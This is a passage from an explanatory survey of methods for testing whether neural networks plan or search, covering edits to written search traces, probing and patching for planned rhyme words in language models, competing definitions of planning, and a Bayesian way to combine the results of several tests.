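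Swapped traces may work better in mazes because a network can trace many parts of a route in parallel, while the steps of a long calculation usually have to be done in order. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it suggests that a result from one task shouldn't settle the question for another.

### Editing the trace

The most direct test is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes with it. Without its wall, the four-square maze has two equally short routes, and A*'s plan goes through whichever of 1 0 and 0 1 it closes first. Both traces are correct. The tester supplies one trace and lets the model write the plan, then does the same with the other. A model that takes its plan from the trace should switch routes, while one that ignores the trace would do so only by chance.

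This edit tests only the final step, in which the model could copy the route. To test the search itself, the tester can change a number partway through the trace and let the model continue. In the original example, suppose we change the estimate for 1 0 from c1 to c3 just before A* chooses between the two squares. The sums are now 4 and 2, so the next line should close 0 1. If the model still closes 1 0, the written estimates don't control its choice. It may be recalculating the estimate from the coordinates, so the tester should also try changing a cost so far, which is harder to recover from the maze.

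A third edit replaces the whole trace with one from another problem, or with meaningless tokens of the same length. If accuracy stays about the same, the model didn't need the trace's content. If accuracy falls sharply, the model may have needed the content, or the strange text may have disrupted it. Swapping in a correct trace for a slightly different maze is more informative, because the tester can predict which wrong plan the model will write if it relies on the trace.

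*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports that a navigation model's performance collapsed when it was given a fixed trace. The paper uses a second intervention to argue that the model was not just copying phrases such as "turn right". But these traces state a conclusion, so the decision could depend on that conclusion and not on the reasoning behind it.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, studied which parts of a written search matter. They collected 9,696 reasoning traces from 14 models, including DeepSeek-R1, playing four-in-a-row on a 4×9 board, and used GPT-5 to convert each trace into a tree of the moves it mentioned. They then tried to predict the chosen move either by evaluating the positions at the end of each written line and working backwards, or by evaluating only the position right after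 each candidate move.

The shallow method predicted moves better for every model the researchers analysed. On turns where only one method was right, the shallow one was right 1,236 times and the deep one 512 times. Deleting selected paragraphs from the traces also showed that the moves depended mostly on the shallow parts. The models therefore wrote out look-ahead that had little effect on what they played. They did compare several candidate moves, which is a form of search, but the search that affected their moves was only about one move deep.

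### Comparing the trace with an algorithm

A program can also replay a trace and check whether every step is legal. Valmeekam and colleagues' validator rejects a trace that enters a wall, jumps to a non-adjacent square, closes a square that is not on the frontier, or never closes the goal. It also rejects a trace that implies a different plan from the one the model gives. This last error is worth counting separately because it shows directly that the answer does not match the written search.

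The validator doesn't check whether the model closed the square with the lowest sum. A search that picked frontier squares at random could pass, so a valid trace is evidence that the model explored legally, but not that it followed A*. To test for A*, the tester has to check that each square the model closed had the lowest sum on the frontier or tied for it.

One illegal step makes a long trace invalid, even if that step did not affect the answer. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) checks written proofs with the proof checker Lean and scores the whole trace separately from the final proof. In one case, the trace contained an invalid step on a branch the model later abandoned, but the final proof was valid. A high rate of invalid traces is therefore weaker evidence against a written search when the errors occur only on abandoned branches.

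*Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models* (2026) distinguishes *step accuracy*, how often the model chooses the right next action given a correct history, from *rollout accuracy*, how often it completes the whole procedure by itself. A model that gets 99% of steps right would complete only 37% of 100-step searches if its errors were independent. Recording where the first error occurs helps show whether the model never learned the procedure or made a rare slip.

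If the model doesn't follow one known algorithm, the tester can compare the states it visits with those that several algorithms visit. Gandhi and colleagues divided the number of states that two traces shared by the number in the longer trace. Their model's overlap was highest, at 0.57, with a depth-first strategy and lowest, at 0.27, with a breadth-first one. They concluded that the model didn't follow any single strategy. This score ignores the order of visits. Two different algorithms may also overlap heavily on a small problem, so a report should include the overlap between the algorithms.

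The length of a trace can show that a model is imitating a familiar style. In the study by Valmeekam and colleagues, the lengths of the model's traces had a rank correlation of 0.98 with those of A* on mazes like the ones in training, but only 0.02 on unfamiliar mazes. On 100 mazes with no walls, which A* would solve with very little work, the model solved only 5 and often wrote until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

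### Trying larger problems

A model that has learned a search algorithm should be able to run it for longer than it did in training, although small errors will add up. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on mazes whose A* traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long, then tested it outside that range:

| Length of the A* trace | Correct plans | Valid traces among them |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% |
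| 1,000 to 3,500 | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500 to 4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000 to 4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

The model's accuracy was 67.8% on mazes in the training range. If those mazes averaged 2,250 tokens and the model made errors at a constant rate per token, its accuracy would be about 48% on the longest mazes and at least 84% on the shortest. Its actual accuracy was much lower on both. Accumulated errors therefore can't explain the whole pattern, and the model seems to have learned a procedure that works best at familiar lengths.

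A control for hidden computation makes the same test more informative. The tester can train a second model on traces swapped between problems and compare the two models at each problem size, as Puduppully and colleagues did. If both succeed at a given size, the network can solve those problems without a meaningful trace. If only the model trained on matching traces succeeds, the written steps supplied something the network could not compute, or did not learn to compute, in its activations. Editing the traces at those sizes would show which steps the answer depends on.

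## Looking for planned words in language models

A language model that writes no search trace may still prepare for a word it will write later. Researchers call this *latent planning* because it happens in the activations rather than in the text. Rhyming couplets are the most common test, since the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first, and the words in between have to lead up to it.

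### Why predicting a later word is not enough

An obvious first step is to train a probe on the activations at one token to predict a word that the model will write several tokens later. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, explain why a probe can succeed without finding a plan. Suppose a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe can learn that the activations for 6 are followed by 12 three numbers later, but the model only has to add two each time, so it may not represent 12 until it gets there.

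They found a similar gap in a more natural task. Following an earlier study that equated successful probing with planning, they gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced an animal. Before Llama 3 8B wrote anything, a probe could predict which of four common animals the model would choose, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7, compared with about 0.25 for guessing.

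Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the activations at the prompt's last token, in every layer, with those from a story that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, fewer than 10% of the continuations switched to the other story's animal, and most kept the original one. The probe may have detected details of the story that make one animal more likely, and the model can use those details again when it names the animal.

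### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen therefore define latent planning by what a representation causes. A model plans if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

- *Forward planning*: the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept, and not merely as the very next token.
- *Backward planning*: the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that make the later one fit.

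A model completing a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" might write "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and its activations at the line break might already represent "rabbit". If suppressing that representation makes the line end in another word, the first condition holds. If it also replaces "like a starving" with words that suit the new ending, the second holds too. The line "His hunger was a powerful habit" would show both effects.

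The second condition excludes words that the model merely represents before writing them. After reading "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin" and later write it for that reason. But the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was, so "Austin" has not influenced the words before it.

### Replacing a rhyme word in Claude

The carrot couplet comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers approximated part of the model with 30 million features of the kind that Lin and colleagues used on Leela. Many of these features match a recognisable concept, and the researchers traced which ones led to "rabbit". They found that features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. They had expected the model to choose a rhyme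 only when it reached the end of that line.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the middle of the line changed to suit "habit". In another test, they suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green" from a different poem. They tried this at each token in turn, and it changed the final word only when applied at the line break.

They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line ending in "light", the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" with "green" injected and "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" with "rabbit" injected. Neither word rhymes with "light", so the injection overrode the rhyme, and both lines lead naturally to the injected word. This is good evidence for both conditions.

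Other lines did much less to set up the word, such as one about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green". One of the listed successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the 70% may include near-synonyms. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their features missed some plans or because the model does not always plan. The experiments show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a line's last word in advance, but not how often it does.

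### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

A much shorter plan is easier to test. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant" and "a" if it will be "bookkeeper". Hanna and Ameisen tried 458 such descriptions on Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All the models usually wrote "a" when that was correct. The two smallest always wrote "a", the 4B and 8B models did progressively better, and only the 14B model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

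Small models may fail because they can't produce the answer, so the researchers ran a second task with simple subtraction. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left", the model should write that there "is" one dog. The smaller models wrote "are" and then the correct number, 1, so they could do the subtraction, but the answer did not influence the verb.

In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely in cases where a model had failed. To test whether the "accountant" features simply raise the score of "an" directly, as a fixed association between two words, the researchers froze all the other features and repeated the interventions. The effects became much weaker, so the "accountant" features work largely through others that favour a particular article. These results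 meet both conditions, though the planning extends only one word beyond the article.

### Looking up the rhyme late

The same Qwen models did much less planning in couplets. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines, and the 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time. They traced its features and usually found little sign of a chosen ending when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect this position made the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. When the researchers activated these features early in the second line, all but the smallest model produced a rhyme more than two tokens sooner than usual.

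They then weakened the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and strengthened the features for a different sound. In the larger models, about 40% of the new lines rhymed with the new sound, which shows that these models plan a sound in advance, though not necessarily a word.

To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line, then had the model complete each one while steering the model toward the new rhyme. If the earlier words in the steered line had set up that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often from the steered line. It produced the new rhyme about equally often from both.

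A few couplets showed preparation over a shorter distance. In the 14B model, a feature for "night" sometimes became active before the phrase "in the night". The researchers used features like this to steer the model in ordinary stories. Only about 10% of the outputs made sense, contained the intended word and had preceding words that were adapted to it. The share was even lower in the smaller models.

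### Regenerating the last word

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 open-weight models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they averaged the activations at the end of first lines with that sound. They then subtracted one average from another to get a steering vector, which they added at a single token. Except for the models that were worst at rhyming, the steered models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

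After a first line ending in "reddish brick", Gemma 2 9B wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered toward words like "pain", it was more likely to write "enduring sun and rain".

To find out whether the middle of a line prepares for the ending, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word, then had the model complete what was left. The fragment "And stood for years, enduring sun and" gives the model no earlier line to rhyme with, but "rain" is still a natural ending. If the model produces the intended sound more often than chance, the remaining words must favour that sound. Every model did so on its ordinary lines, and lines written under steering favoured the new rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines favoured the original.

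Maar and colleagues conclude that latent planning is universal in these models, starting from 1 billion parameters. Their *regeneration* test is good evidence that the earlier words in a line set up its rhyme, but it doesn't show how early this starts. The words "sun and" set up "rain" only two words ahead, so a model could write as far as "enduring" without having planned an ending and still pass.

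A closer look at Gemma 2 9B also points to late preparation. In four couplets, copying the steered activations of two attention heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect. These heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually had an effect only near the end of the second line.

The researchers also steered the models at the end of a question whose answer was a noun. In all 23 models, steering toward a noun that takes "a" made "a" more common and "an" less common. This result is compatible with the failure of the smallest Qwen models, because strong steering can change how often a model writes "an" even if the model would not choose the right article unaided. The steering vector also contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of questions, which may include the article itself. Without a control like Hanna and Ameisen's frozen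 features, the shift is weaker evidence that the noun determined the article.

### Readable at the line break, but rarely used there

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared probing and patching in 14 models. The probes predicted the rhyme word better from the line break than from the first token of the second line, and this advantage generally grew with model size. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequency, so the information was specific to the rhyming task.

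The patching test used pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, which was "fright" in one and "fear" in the other. Each patch replaced the activations at one token of the "fright" line with those from the "fear" line, and the test measured how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". After one successful patch, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear".

| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
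|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

In the other ten models, patching the line break produced the new rhyme at most 7% of the time. Each figure comes from 100 completions based on only five pairs of lines, but the gap between 67% and 7% is too large for the small number of pairs to matter much. Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B are therefore clear cases where a probe finds information at a token whose activations the output does not depend on.

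In Gemma 3 27B, by contrast, the choice of rhyme depends on the activations at the last word up to about layer 30, and after that on those at the line break. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads. When they patched only what these heads carry from the last word to the line break, 57% of completions used the new rhyme, compared with 63% when they replaced all the activations at the line break in the most effective layer.

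This shows where the model keeps the information that determines the rhyme, but not that it has already chosen a rhyme word. Three of the heads attend almost entirely to the last word of the first line, so they may only copy "fright" or its sound, and the model could choose between "night" and "light" much later. An intervention that injects a particular non-rhyming word, like the one by Lindsey and colleagues, gives better evidence of a planned word.

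The high figures for the last word are even weaker evidence of planning. In the early layers, the activations at "fright" represent little more than the word itself, so replacing them is much like editing the prompt. The same problem affects Maar and colleagues' steering at the last word, which typically worked best in the lower layers.

### A stress test on small models

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the Claude result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. At the line break, he suppressed features for the natural rhyme and injected a feature for a different word, then let the model write the whole line. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, while the rhyme stayed the same. When he injected "around", a typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out."

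Jacopin's features may have been unsuitable for this test, because he selected ones that directly promote a word as output, whereas Lindsey and colleagues traced theirs back from a finished line. So he also tried patching without features, replacing Gemma 2 2B's activations at the line break in one poem with those from another. The two poems in each pair were identical except for the last word of the third line, and the model wrote the fourth line. After patching, 11 of 1,260 lines had the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

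The model rhymed with its own third line only 28% of the time, so even a perfect transfer would have changed only about that share of the lines. But Jacopin calculated that the test could have detected a rate as low as 1.4%. He concludes only that he could find no plan for the rhyme at the line break, not that small models improvise.

### Method, model or definition

The studies agree about the line break more than their titles suggest. Maar and colleagues also steered at the line break and found a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui, who did not test Gemma 2, got the same pattern when they repeated their main comparison with steering vectors. So differences in method can't explain why some models use the line break and others don't.

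Whether the effect appears depends partly on model size. Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B show it, while the smaller Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 12B don't. But Llama 3.1 70B is larger than any of these and doesn't show it. Nobody has identified what in Gemma's design or training makes the difference.

Differences in method probably explain much of the disagreement about backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model toward the new rhyme while it finished the line, and they left the first line in the prompt. Either influence could hide a modest contribution from the words leading up to the rhyme. Maar and colleagues removed both, so their test is more sensitive to slight preparation. Both teams studied Qwen 3 models, and their results are compatible if those models prepare for a rhyme over the last few words but not over the whole line.

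The remaining disagreement is about definitions. Maar and colleagues call planning universal because they count as planning any representation at the end of the first line that changes the rhyme and the words before it. Ma and Rui look for a token whose activations redirect the rhyme, and don't test whether the words leading up to the rhyme change too. Hanna and Ameisen require both effects and find little planning beyond a few tokens. A claim that a model "plans its rhymes" should therefore specify whether the model represents a sound or a particular word, how many tokens in advance, and whether the words in between depend on that representation.

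Patching the line break may fail to change the rhyme even if the model uses the information there, because the model can also attend to the last word of the first line. To check, the tester can patch the line break and also block the second line from attending to that word. If the patched rhyme then appears, the model can use the information at the line break.

### Several candidate words

Anthropic returned to the carrot couplet with a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes a method that translates activations into text. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction.

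At the line break, the description repeatedly mentioned "rabbit" as a likely ending, along with "habit". But Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, warns that such descriptions can be wrong. This description mentioned a white jacket that was not in the prompt. So the description alone is no better evidence of a plan than a probe result.

The researchers therefore edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference at the line break. The model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house", in about equal numbers. One result was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd lines.

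This is good evidence that the activations at the line break influence the ending in Opus 4.6 too. It is weaker evidence that the model had planned a particular word, because the edit also replaced carrots with cheese, which could suggest a mouse by association. The example line also keeps the words "His hunger was like a", which suit either animal, so we can learn little from it about backward planning.

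Holding one goal word in advance and writing toward it is look-ahead. Runtime search would also require the model to compare where several candidate words lead. The two Claude studies come closest to showing this, since "rabbit" and "habit" were active together in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the edited activations in Opus 4.6 led to two different endings. But a heuristic could produce both candidates because they rhyme with "grab it", then select "rabbit" because it goes with "carrot", without the model considering what line it could write for either word. Neither study tests whether the model compares those possible lines.

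A tester could start by adding a rule to the prompt that only one candidate word can satisfy, such as a required opening for the second line. If the opening is "He could not break the", the features for "habit" should become stronger than those for "rabbit" at the line break. That would only be suggestive, because "break" and "habit" often occur together. For stronger evidence, the tester would have to find where the model represents how well a line could lead to each word, and lower that value for one word without changing the features for the word itself. If the model then chose the other word and wrote a line to suit it, it would have chosen the ending by comparing those values.

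## Combining the tests into one judgement

Tests of the same network often give conflicting results, as probing and patching did for rhymes in Qwen 3 32B. Whether such a model counts as planning depends on the criterion, so a tester should choose one before weighing the results.

### What each criterion requires

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) proposes a criterion for planning that is meant for any language model and any task. Researchers find a feature that promotes a word the model will write later, then suppress it. They count the feature as planning only if the later word disappears and the words leading up to it change. If the feature matters only just before the model writes the word, they call this improvisation.

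The researchers applied the criterion to programming tasks that Gemma 2 2B could solve. In one, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. After naming the list, it wrote a comma, which left room to specify that element. When the researchers suppressed a feature for "1", the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. The model improvised on other tasks and on the carrot couplet, which it completed with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit."

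Nainani and colleagues also give the verdict "can't say" when the later word already appears in the prompt, or when suppressing the feature turns the output into nonsense.

| Study | What the network must do | Must it compare several plans? |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues | Form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them | Not necessarily |
| Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, for search | Consider many plans and pick the one it evaluates as best | Yes |
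| Hanna and Ameisen | Represent a later word in a way that causes both that word and earlier words that suit it | No |
| Nainani and colleagues | Contain a feature whose suppression removes a later word and changes the words before it | No |
| Ma and Rui, for a "causally active planning site" | Change its rhyme when the tester replaces the activations at one token | No |

A model could meet any of the three language-model criteria by representing a single word in advance, which is look-ahead but not search. Nainani and colleagues' criterion also accepts any change in the earlier words, even if the original words did nothing to prepare for the later one. In one of their examples, the feature was in the first layer, at the word "find" in the request, about 160 tokens before the formula it supposedly helped to plan. Suppressing it may only have changed how the model processed the request.

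### The eleven findings in the Station paper

A longer list, published in October 2026, looks like a checklist for planning but had a different purpose. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested whether AI agents could rediscover published results without seeing them. Their system, Station, lets six agents run experiments and share papers with one another. For one task, Du and Chung supplied a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether such agents form internal plans and how the plans guide behaviour. The AI agents had no internet access. To score their reports, Du and Chung divided the findings of Bush and colleagues into eleven items:

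- **Probing:** the network represents future moves or their effects, several steps ahead, in its recurrent memory, and a probe can read them from individual squares.
- **Planning features:** the plan improves as the network computes, the network revises blocked or inferior routes, paths grow from both boxes and targets, and several partial plans grow at once.
- **Intervention:** editing the representation changes the plan as intended, the edit uses the probe's own vector, and it diverts the Sokoban agent from a short route to a long one in specially built levels.

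Station recovered an average of 8.33 items, or 75.8%, over three runs. Rival systems scored between 6.1% and 19.2%. Station's agents did best on probing but did not discover that paths grow from both ends.

These scores measure how much of a paper the AI agents rediscovered, not how strongly a network plans. The list would be too strict as a test for planning, because a network can plan without recurrent memory or paths that grow from both ends. It would also be too lenient if a tester just counted items, because a network could satisfy ten of the eleven without revising a bad route, the only item that directly concerns evaluation.

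### An order of work

The rival systems in the Station study did badly partly because they chose unsuitable probe targets early on, which hindered their later experiments. It is therefore worth spending time on the hypotheses before experimenting on the network. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a claim that evidence could refute needs a stable component to intervene on, predictable effects and clear criteria for success. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends setting numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that researchers can't quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one.

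1. **State the rival explanations and their predictions.** If a rival predicts the same result as search on every planned test, stop and redesign the tests.
2. **Run the cheap behavioural tests,** with harder look-ahead and altered problems. Stop if a simple rule or a shallow solver does as well as the network, because look-ahead then has nothing to explain. If the network fails, check its earlier layers before stopping, since later layers can override a correct solution. Sandmann and colleagues found signs of this in four more Leela networks.
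3. **Probe for the state and for future moves.** If the probe does no better than probes on the raw input and on an untrained network, try other labels. If those fail too, drop the claim about that representation.
4. **Intervene on what the probe found.** If the edits have no more effect than random edits of the same size, stop and report only that the information is readable. First, though, try editing several components together. In Gemma 3 27B, replacing the output of single attention heads at the line break had no measurable effect, but replacing five together produced the new rhyme 46% of the time.
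5. **Try a new goal.** If the network fails, limit the claim to the goal it was trained on. The earlier evidence still stands.

Stopping early saves work but can miss networks that search. The same problem arises in medicine when only patients who test positive on a first test are given a second. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) points out that the second test then cannot correct a false negative on the first. Suppose a network that searches has an 80% chance of passing each of four tests. If the errors are independent, it has only a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of passing all four, so a tester who stopped at the first failure would miss 59% of such networks. A tester should therefore stop only at a result that a searching network would rarely produce, and count other failures as evidence against search while continuing to test.

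### What can mislead each test

| Test | What can pass without search | What can search and still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Harder look-ahead | A network that traces a single line back from the goal | A search that runs out of steps, or whose result later layers override |
| Extra thinking time | A heuristic that takes several steps to compute | A network with no memory between steps |
| New goal or rewards | A separate habit for each goal, or stored predictions of future states | A search whose heuristics suit only the old goal |
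| New wording | A fixed procedure, such as unstacking every block first | A network that misreads the new names |
| Altered structure | A rule that traces the changed route without comparing it with others | A search with poor heuristics for unfamiliar layouts |
| Probe for the board or map | A heuristic that uses the current position | A network that stores the position in a form the probe can't read |
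| Probe for future moves | A network that contains clues to its later moves but doesn't use them | A network that stores its plan in a form the labels don't match |
| Patching or steering | A multi-move pattern that uses the same information | A network that keeps copies of its plan elsewhere |
| Ablation | A network that needs the component for something else | A network in which other components take over |
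| Written search trace | A model that ignores the lines it writes | A model that searches in its activations |
| Signs of two lines at once | Two stored patterns that compete for one output | A search that examines one line after another |

Ablation can mislead in either direction. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer in a language model, another layer increased its effect to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found partial compensation across model sizes and families. A small drop in performance is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the disabled component.

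A large drop in performance after ablating a component doesn't show what the component does, even when a probe can read a future move from it. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues that researchers shouldn't assign such a component a role without an intervention that tests for that role. In a chess network, that could mean patching the component with activations from a position with a different third move.

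### An illustrative calculation

A tester can combine conflicting results with Bayes' rule. For each result, the tester estimates a *likelihood ratio*, which is the chance of that result if the hypothesis is true divided by its chance if the rival hypothesis is true. The tester then multiplies the odds before the test by this ratio to get the odds after it.

This example uses an invented chess network and made-up percentages. We start with even odds on whether the network has a general look-ahead procedure or relies on multi-move patterns and other heuristics.

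| Result | Chance if it looks ahead | Chance if it uses patterns | Likelihood ratio | Odds of look-ahead so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays accurate on deeper puzzles | 60% | 20% | 3 | 3 to 1 |
| It rejects a familiar sacrifice when a moved piece spoils it | 60% | 30% | 2 | 6 to 1 |
| A probe reads its next move but one | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 9 to 1 |
| Patching that move's target square changes its choice | 80% | 20% | 4 | 36 to 1 |
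| It fails when given a new goal | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 24 to 1 |

Odds of 24 to 1 correspond to a probability of 24/25, or 96%. The failure on the new goal lowers the odds only slightly, because most networks of either kind would fail that test. The probe also adds little, because it would often succeed on a network that uses patterns.

The 96% is the probability that the network looks ahead, not that it searches. Suppose we began by thinking that a network with look-ahead was equally likely to follow one line or compare several. If both kinds would pass these five tests equally often, the results can't distinguish them, and the probability of search is half of 96%, or 48%.

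### When two tests share a flaw

Multiplying the ratios assumes that, whichever hypothesis is true, the result of one test doesn't affect how likely each result of another test is. Fanshawe and colleagues call this a "strong assumption" for medical tests. It fails in the example if the depth test and the patching test use the same filtered puzzles and the filter favours puzzles that a stored pattern can solve.

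Suppose every pattern-based network that passes the depth test also passes the patching test, because the same pattern produces both results. A pattern-based network then has a 20% chance of passing both, rather than the 20% × 20% = 4% it would have if the tests were independent. A network that looks ahead still has a 60% × 80% = 48% chance. The combined likelihood ratio is therefore 48/20 = 2.4, compared with 12 from multiplying the separate ratios. The odds of look-ahead fall from 24:1 to 4.8:1, and its probability from 96% to 83%.

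If the patching result also makes the probe's success almost certain, the probe adds no evidence either. Dropping its ratio of 1.5 leaves odds of 3.2 to 1, or 76%, even though all five results are unchanged.

*Honey authenticity*, a paper on reporting laboratory tests of honey, suggests, as a cautious rule, counting only one of two strongly correlated findings. Here, that would give odds of 6 to 1 or 8 to 1, depending on which test we kept. Both are too high, because a network that looks ahead sometimes fails the patching test, while a pattern-based network that has passed the depth test never fails it. It is safer to estimate the chance of both results together.

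The research on Leela may have this problem. Jenner and colleagues, Cruz, and Sandmann and colleagues all used puzzles chosen with a weak-network filter. If the filter favours stored patterns, the three papers provide fewer than three independent pieces of evidence. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* warns that repeating a medical test under the same conditions may not give an independent result, and recommends a different kind of test. For Leela, this could mean choosing puzzles without a weak network, or removing a combination of moves from the training data.

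Repeating an experiment on new networks tests whether a result was an accident of one training run. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more Sokoban agents and showed that path channels were not such an accident, but a flaw in how they identified the channels could affect the results for all five agents.

Two measures can also agree because they have a common cause. Bush and colleagues tested their Sokoban agent repeatedly during the first 50 million steps of training. As probes became better at reading its plans, the agent also gained more from extra thinking time. We would expect this if the agent uses the time to improve its plans, but both measures could also rise because the agent was getting better at the game. Their steering experiments are stronger evidence for the link because they changed the agent's plans directly.

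### Wording the finding

A finding should identify the system, the inputs, the number of steps ahead, whether the evidence covers one line or several, and how much of the performance depends on the mechanism. Jenner and colleagues limit their own claim to look-ahead "in certain states". A fuller version might read:

On tactical puzzles that Leela's policy network solves and a much weaker network fails, Leela's choice of move depends on information about where its following move, two turns later, will land. The main experiments follow one line of play. They cover 2.5% of an initial set of 900,000 puzzles and do not measure how much of the network's playing strength depends on look-ahead.

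To estimate how much performance depends on a mechanism, the tester can compare the network's accuracy before and after ablation with the accuracy of guessing:

share = (intact accuracy − ablated accuracy) / (intact accuracy − guessing accuracy).

If ablating a component lowers accuracy from 80% to 50%, and guessing would score 30%, the component's estimated share of the above-chance accuracy is 30/50, or 60%. This estimate is too low if other components compensate and too high if the ablation damages unrelated computation. The report should therefore include an ablation of similar size elsewhere in the network for comparison.

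The wording of the judgement matters too. Ma and Rui call information that a probe can read "planning-compatible", and reserve "causally active" for activations that change the output when replaced. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes that researchers describe every claim in the same basic terms, including components, interventions and measured effects, and confirm it on unfamiliar inputs. It also proposes labelling work that skips these checks "largely uncertain".

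A negative finding needs as much detail as a positive one. "The model does not plan" is too broad if the tester examined only one token. It is better to say that replacing the activations at the line break did not change the rhyme, and to give the smallest effect the experiment could have detected.
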